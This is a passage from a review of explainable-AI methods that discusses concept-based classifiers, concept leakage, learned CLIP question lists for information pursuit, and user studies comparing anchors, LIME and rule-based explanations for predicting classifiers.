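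Concepts can be compared across images only after someone has decided which scores count as "yes", which weakens one of the main arguments for using them. "The belly is yellow" recurs in many photographs, but an exact score such as "yellow belly: 0.8164" recurs about as rarely as a colour patch does.

### Exact reasons over concepts

Exact reasons contained hundreds of features when each feature was a pixel. They could be much shorter if the features were concepts, but the guarantee would cover less.

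A concept-based classifier has two parts, a detector that turns the picture into answers and a second network that turns the answers into a class. A solver can search for an exact reason in the second network alone. It might prove that four answers are enough for "goldfinch" whatever the other 308 are. The second network can be small. One that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe for the bird attributes has hidden layers of 100 and 25 neurons, far fewer than recent verifiers have handled.

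The proof would take the answers as given, so it would hold even if the detector had mistaken a yellow flower for the belly. To include the detector, the solver would have to check every picture that produces the four answers, which would bring back the difficulties of working with pixels. The solver would also need constraints to exclude impossible birds, such as one with a bill both longer and shorter than its head.

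### Learning which questions to ask

Any method that uses a list of concepts is limited by that list. Earlier versions of information pursuit took their lists from experts or language models, and such lists can leave out important concepts or include ones that are useless for the task. Kolek and colleagues instead learn the list from the training data.

CLIP represents every phrase as a point in a space with many dimensions, where phrases with similar meanings lie close together. The method starts with one point for each question and moves the points to improve the classifier's accuracy. After each move, it replaces every point with the nearest phrase from a pool of about 300,000 written by language models, so the classifier always works with actual phrases. The final list has fewer than 1,000 phrases.

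When a question changes, what the querier (the network that chooses the next question) has learned about it goes out of date. This happens, for example, if question 12 turns from "driver" into "van on the road". Kolek and colleagues therefore update the querier and the classifier four times with a fixed list of questions, then update the list once, and repeat. Compared with updating everything together, this raised accuracy from 87.0% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 74.5% on the birds. It made almost no difference on a 100-class sample of ImageNet and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-100.

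Across six datasets, the learned lists were more accurate than lists a language model had written for the task, and they narrowed the gap to an unrestricted network that used the same CLIP features. The starting list mattered little, as random phrases, a representative sample of the pool and a language model's list all led to results within five points of each other.

Kolek and colleagues say that this accuracy doesn't reduce interpretability, because every question is still a readable phrase, but their own examples cast doubt on this. During training, "reins" became "zebra stripes shining", "wide mouth" became "freight maul", and "wood or gas fueled" became "horns blaring". A photograph cannot show a sound, so a "yes" to "horns blaring" must mean that the picture resembles those that CLIP associates with the phrase, perhaps pictures of traffic. The phrase is readable, but it doesn't describe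 what the model detected. Training favors questions that separate the classes, whether or not their answers are literally true.

### Scores that carry more than their name

The main objection to concepts is concept leakage, in which a classifier uses information that the concept's name does not mention. Suppose a detector gives goldfinches a score of about 0.82 for "yellow belly" and yellow warblers about 0.87. The classifier can tell the two species apart by this score, even though both have yellow bellies. The explanation would attribute the prediction to the yellow belly, although the classifier was relying on some other difference between the birds that happened to affect the score.

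A single score can carry much more of such information than a "yes" or "no", which carries at most 1 bit. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits, enough in principle to identify any one of 100 classes.

The usual remedy is to round each score to "yes" or "no". Kolek and colleagues measured the loss from this rounding with a fixed number of questions.

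| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy with scores | Accuracy with yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 82.5% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 50 | 87.7% | 84.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 100 | 81.7% | 74.5% |
| Cars | 100 | 87.2% | 82.4% |

The losses range from 0.8 to 7.3 points. If a method's reported accuracy with scores is high, some of that accuracy may come from leakage. The losses don't measure leakage directly, because a score can also contain legitimate information, such as how yellow the belly is or how certain the detector is about it.

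The concept version of the prover-verifier game is one such method, since Arthur receives CLIP's actual scores for 32 concepts when classifying photographs. Its 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is close to the 82.5% that Kolek and colleagues achieved with 50 scores, and well above their 75.2% with yes-or-no answers. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Morgana does not solve this problem. She can discourage a code based on which concepts Merlin selects, but a score that identifies the correct class helps Arthur no matter who selects it.

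Kolek and colleagues use a second kind of rounding when they replace each learned point with a real phrase. Without this step, a question could be any point in CLIP's space, including one that no phrase describes. The step lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on the birds, but raised it by 0.3 on the cars.

Rounding limits the information in each answer, but a long list of answers can still contain hidden information. One hundred yes-or-no answers can carry up to 100 bits, far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. A detector that recognises the species before it answers would still output only "yes" or "no".

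### Detectors that make mistakes

Rounding also doesn't correct wrong answers, such as CLIP's "yes" to "anemone" for a jellyfish. Training on the detector's own answers protects the prediction from these errors, but not the explanation. Kolek and colleagues conclude that a method that keeps both kinds of rounding will need a more accurate answering system than CLIP to match unrestricted networks.

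Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness. If the extractor's concepts are noisy or mixed together, accuracy and clarity suffer, and a system built on CLIP inherits some of its biases. They also cite Debole and colleagues (2025), who found that concepts learned this way can differ from what experts mean by them even when the classifier performs well.

With hand-labelled pictures, researchers could test this more directly by replacing the detector's answers with correct ones and running the rest of the classifier unchanged. If the classifier relies only on the named concepts, its accuracy should rise or stay the same. If accuracy falls, the detector's answers probably contained information beyond those concepts, or the classifier had adapted to the detector's usual mistakes. For the birds, the test would need careful new labels for individual photographs, because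 the majority-vote labels identify the species.

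## Whether people can use the explanations to predict the classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors to help people predict a classifier's output on new inputs. Better features and more realistic fillings are of little use if readers still misapply the rule. Being able to predict the classifier, trusting it only when it is right, and liking an explanation's format are different things, but studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

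### Simulated readers

The 2018 tests on held-out records from three tables used programs to simulate people. When given an anchor, the program predicted the classifier's output only if all the anchor's conditions held.

LIME's weights come with no such instruction, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two LIME readers. One applied the weights to every record. The other made a prediction only when the weights gave a probability above a threshold, which was tuned until this reader was as precise as the anchor reader.

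| Data and classifier | Precision: anchors | Precision: LIME everywhere | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
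| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The gap in precision is large, but the comparison is between a reader who can abstain and one who never does. For the neural network on the rearrest data, the average anchor applied to only about one record in 90. At equal precision, LIME covered more records in five of the nine cases, and anchors covered more in the other four.

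That second comparison favours LIME, because the tuning used the same held-out records. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real reader could not have found the right one. Readers can also see more than one anchor. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the records.

### The study of 26 students

Real readers may overlook a condition or apply a rule where it doesn't hold, so Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student started with either the income data or the rearrest data, looked at ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations, and then predicted its output for ten new records. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. They then repeated the procedure on the other dataset with the other type of explanation.

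Two further tasks used visual question answering. For each picture, the students predicted the program's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. They saw a LIME explanation for one picture and an anchor for the other.

Students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of a student's predictions that were correct, and perceived coverage is the share of questions on which the student made a prediction.

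| Task | Explanations seen | Precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| | 1 LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| | 1 anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| | 2 LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| | 2 anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | None | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| | 1 LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| | 1 anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
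| | 2 LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| | 2 anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |
| First picture | None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 |
| | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| | Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | None | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| | Anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

The picture tasks give the clearest support for anchors. For the first picture, students answered far more questions with LIME than without an explanation, but were right slightly less often. They were also faster with anchors than with LIME in all six comparisons.

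The tables are less one-sided. With one explanation of the rearrest classifier, people who saw LIME were as precise as those who saw anchors and answered more than twice as many questions. With two explanations of the income classifier, people who saw LIME were slightly more precise and still answered more questions. Multiplying precision by coverage in that second case gives roughly 71% of all questions predicted correctly with LIME and 54% with anchors, and about 8% predicted wrongly with either.

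Students answered more questions about the income data when they saw a second anchor, but their precision fell from 100.0% to 87.4%. The samples are too small to say why. If the students split evenly, each condition had 13 people and 130 questions, and the perfect score comes from about 56 predictions. With a second LIME explanation, precision rose by 22 points on one table and fell by 25 on the other, so it may depend heavily on which explanations people happened to see.

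All the participants also knew some machine learning. The results say little about a loan applicant who has never heard of a classifier.

### When readers have to answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) object that the "I don't know" option rewards explanations that apply to very few inputs. In their study, participants had to make a prediction for every input. The classifier was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants could not do well by guessing the true label.

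They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One classifier judged film reviews and the other predicted income, using the same type of network as the 2018 paper. There were two kinds of test:

- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
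- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its prediction, and had to say what the classifier would predict for an edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods. "Prototype" shows a similar known case, "decision boundary" shows step-by-step edits that change the class, and "composite" combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the two tests combined.

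| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (p = 0.83) | +11.3 (p = 0.014) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (p = 0.70) | +5.0 (p = 0.23) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (p = 0.42) | +1.7 (p = 0.71) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (p = 0.76) | +5.3 (p = 0.27) |
| Composite | +3.8 (p = 0.49) | +0.3 (p = 0.95) |

Only LIME on the income data shows a clear improvement, and this does not establish that LIME is better than anchors, because the two methods differ by only 6 points and the 95% intervals extend about 9 points either side of each estimate. Most conditions had three or four participants. If no explanation had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one of ten p-values would be as low as the one for this result.

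Requiring participants to answer for every input also limits how much anchors can improve their accuracy. Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 71% of the time on the income data, so an anchor that covers 10% of inputs would add only about 3 percentage points, even if participants got all of those inputs right. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that LIME and anchors might do better in the forward test if the examples were chosen for coverage.

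*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) attributes the success of anchors in other studies to simple logic, since the prediction follows if the rule holds and its conditions are met. But the rule doesn't imply any prediction when a condition fails, which is often the case in counterfactual questions. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced it with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied, and the classifier's prediction changed to negative. With the various explanations, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

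The 2018 and 2020 results are therefore compatible, because anchors can help people recognise when they know the answer without helping much on the other inputs. Which matters more, recognising those cases or predicting the rest, depends on whether people can decline to answer.

### Reading a rule and remembering it

Participants in the forward test could not look back at the explanations, and some told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Forgetting may be a bigger problem with rules than with weights. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a small decision tree with a list of weights, both describing the whole classifier. Some participants alternated between the two. The 340 participants, recruited online, predicted 40 outputs and then tried to change 40 others by editing one column. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden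 in others.

| Data | Explanation | Accuracy when visible | Accuracy when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine quality | Rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Participants given weights did about as well when the weights were hidden as when they were visible. On wine quality, they reached 72.3% from memory, 8 points more than participants given rules. On mushrooms, where the classifier was less linear, participants did better with visible rules (78.7%) than with visible weights (65.6%). Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the best format depends on the data, and that rules are harder to recall than to read.

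Changing the prediction was much harder. On wine quality, participants succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. The rules came from a tree that only approximated the classifier, so a rule's cut-off could differ from the classifier's.

These rules were branches of one tree, so every input matched one of them. An anchor applies only to some inputs, and the study didn't test whether people notice when one doesn't apply. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the accuracy figures describe only the readers who understood the display, a little over half of those who tried.

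### Trusting the classifier only when it is right

An anchor can be precise even when the prediction it describes is wrong, and the wording of the explanation can hide this. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) describes a slide stating that the AI would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty for mushrooms that meet all of an anchor's conditions. A reader could easily mistake this for the chance that the mushroom is safe to eat.

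van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested understanding and trust separately. Participants imagined that they had diabetes and received advice from a system to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules such as "below 10 degrees, a lower dose; above 30 degrees, a normal dose". Another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanation. Each experiment had 45 participants, none of them diabetic.

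In the first experiment, people who were given rules were much better at naming the factor that had decided the advice. The type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in this score (partial η² = 0.41). But neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations (p = 0.26). The situations may have been too intuitive for explanations to help much.

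In the second experiment, the system's advice was right only two thirds of the time, and participants had to decide whether to follow it. They followed it more often when given rules (p = 0.049) or examples (p < 0.001) than when given no explanation, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions. The explanations didn't help them recognise when the advice was wrong.

A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), lists one study in which rule-based explanations increased trust and another in which the effect was not significant. Greater trust is an improvement only if people also get better at rejecting the classifier's mistakes.

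### Liking the format

At the end of the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but had been more precise with anchors.

Participants in Hase and Bansal's later study were less enthusiastic about anchors. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, anchors averaged 3.9 for film reviews and 5.0 for income, compared with 4.8 and 5.4 for LIME. Participants rated the composite explanation highly, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

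Such ratings are poor evidence of usefulness. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct predictions, although their data could not rule out a modest link. In the insulin study, people given rules felt they understood the system better than people given no explanation did. Yet across all participants, the correlation between how well people felt they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice was −0.007. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that self-reports measure perceived rather than actual understanding.

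Which explanations people prefer also depends on how they are displayed. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) asked people to rate three displays of the same output for four patients. The raw rules scored significantly lower for usefulness than either a chart or a list of contributing factors (generalised η² = 0.235).

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that 12 participants in a loan task found rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 said the rules were hard to understand because no reasoning supported them. Anchors also come without supporting reasoning.

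Shorter rules are not always more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers and found no strong preference for simple rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. A short anchor may therefore be easier to read without seeming plausible.

### Concepts and questions

No published user study seems to compare concepts with patches directly. According to *ConSim* (2025), no earlier work had tested whether concept-based explanations help people predict a classifier's output.

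*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of image explanations, suggests that concept names alone are not enough. It reports that 16 participants were confused by fixed concept-based explanations. Some edited the picture and watched how the prediction and the explanation changed, and six of them reached a more accurate interpretation that way. But many participants found the edits overwhelming, since there were 64 possible versions of the picture.

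ConSim uses language models in place of human readers, which makes large tests practical. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeats and extends that work and warns that a language model that can already classify the text may predict the classifier's output correctly without using the concepts in the explanation. Its success therefore need not mean that the explanation would help a person.

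There is also little evidence on question-and-answer explanations. The results for information pursuit measure its accuracy and the number of questions it uses, not whether a reader can predict its next classification. *InterroLang* (2023) came closer to testing this. It gave participants a series of different explanations of a text classifier's prediction, and they could guess the output at any point or ask for the next explanation. However, it had only six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper, and each saw only nine texts. Unlike in information pursuit, the participants also chose when to stop.

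For a direct test, researchers could train two versions of information pursuit on the same bird photographs, one with patches and one with named attributes, and match them for accuracy. People would study several explanations from one version and then predict its output for new photographs, half of which it misclassifies. Running the test with and without an "I don't know" option would show whether named attributes help people make better predictions or only help them recognise when they can't make one.
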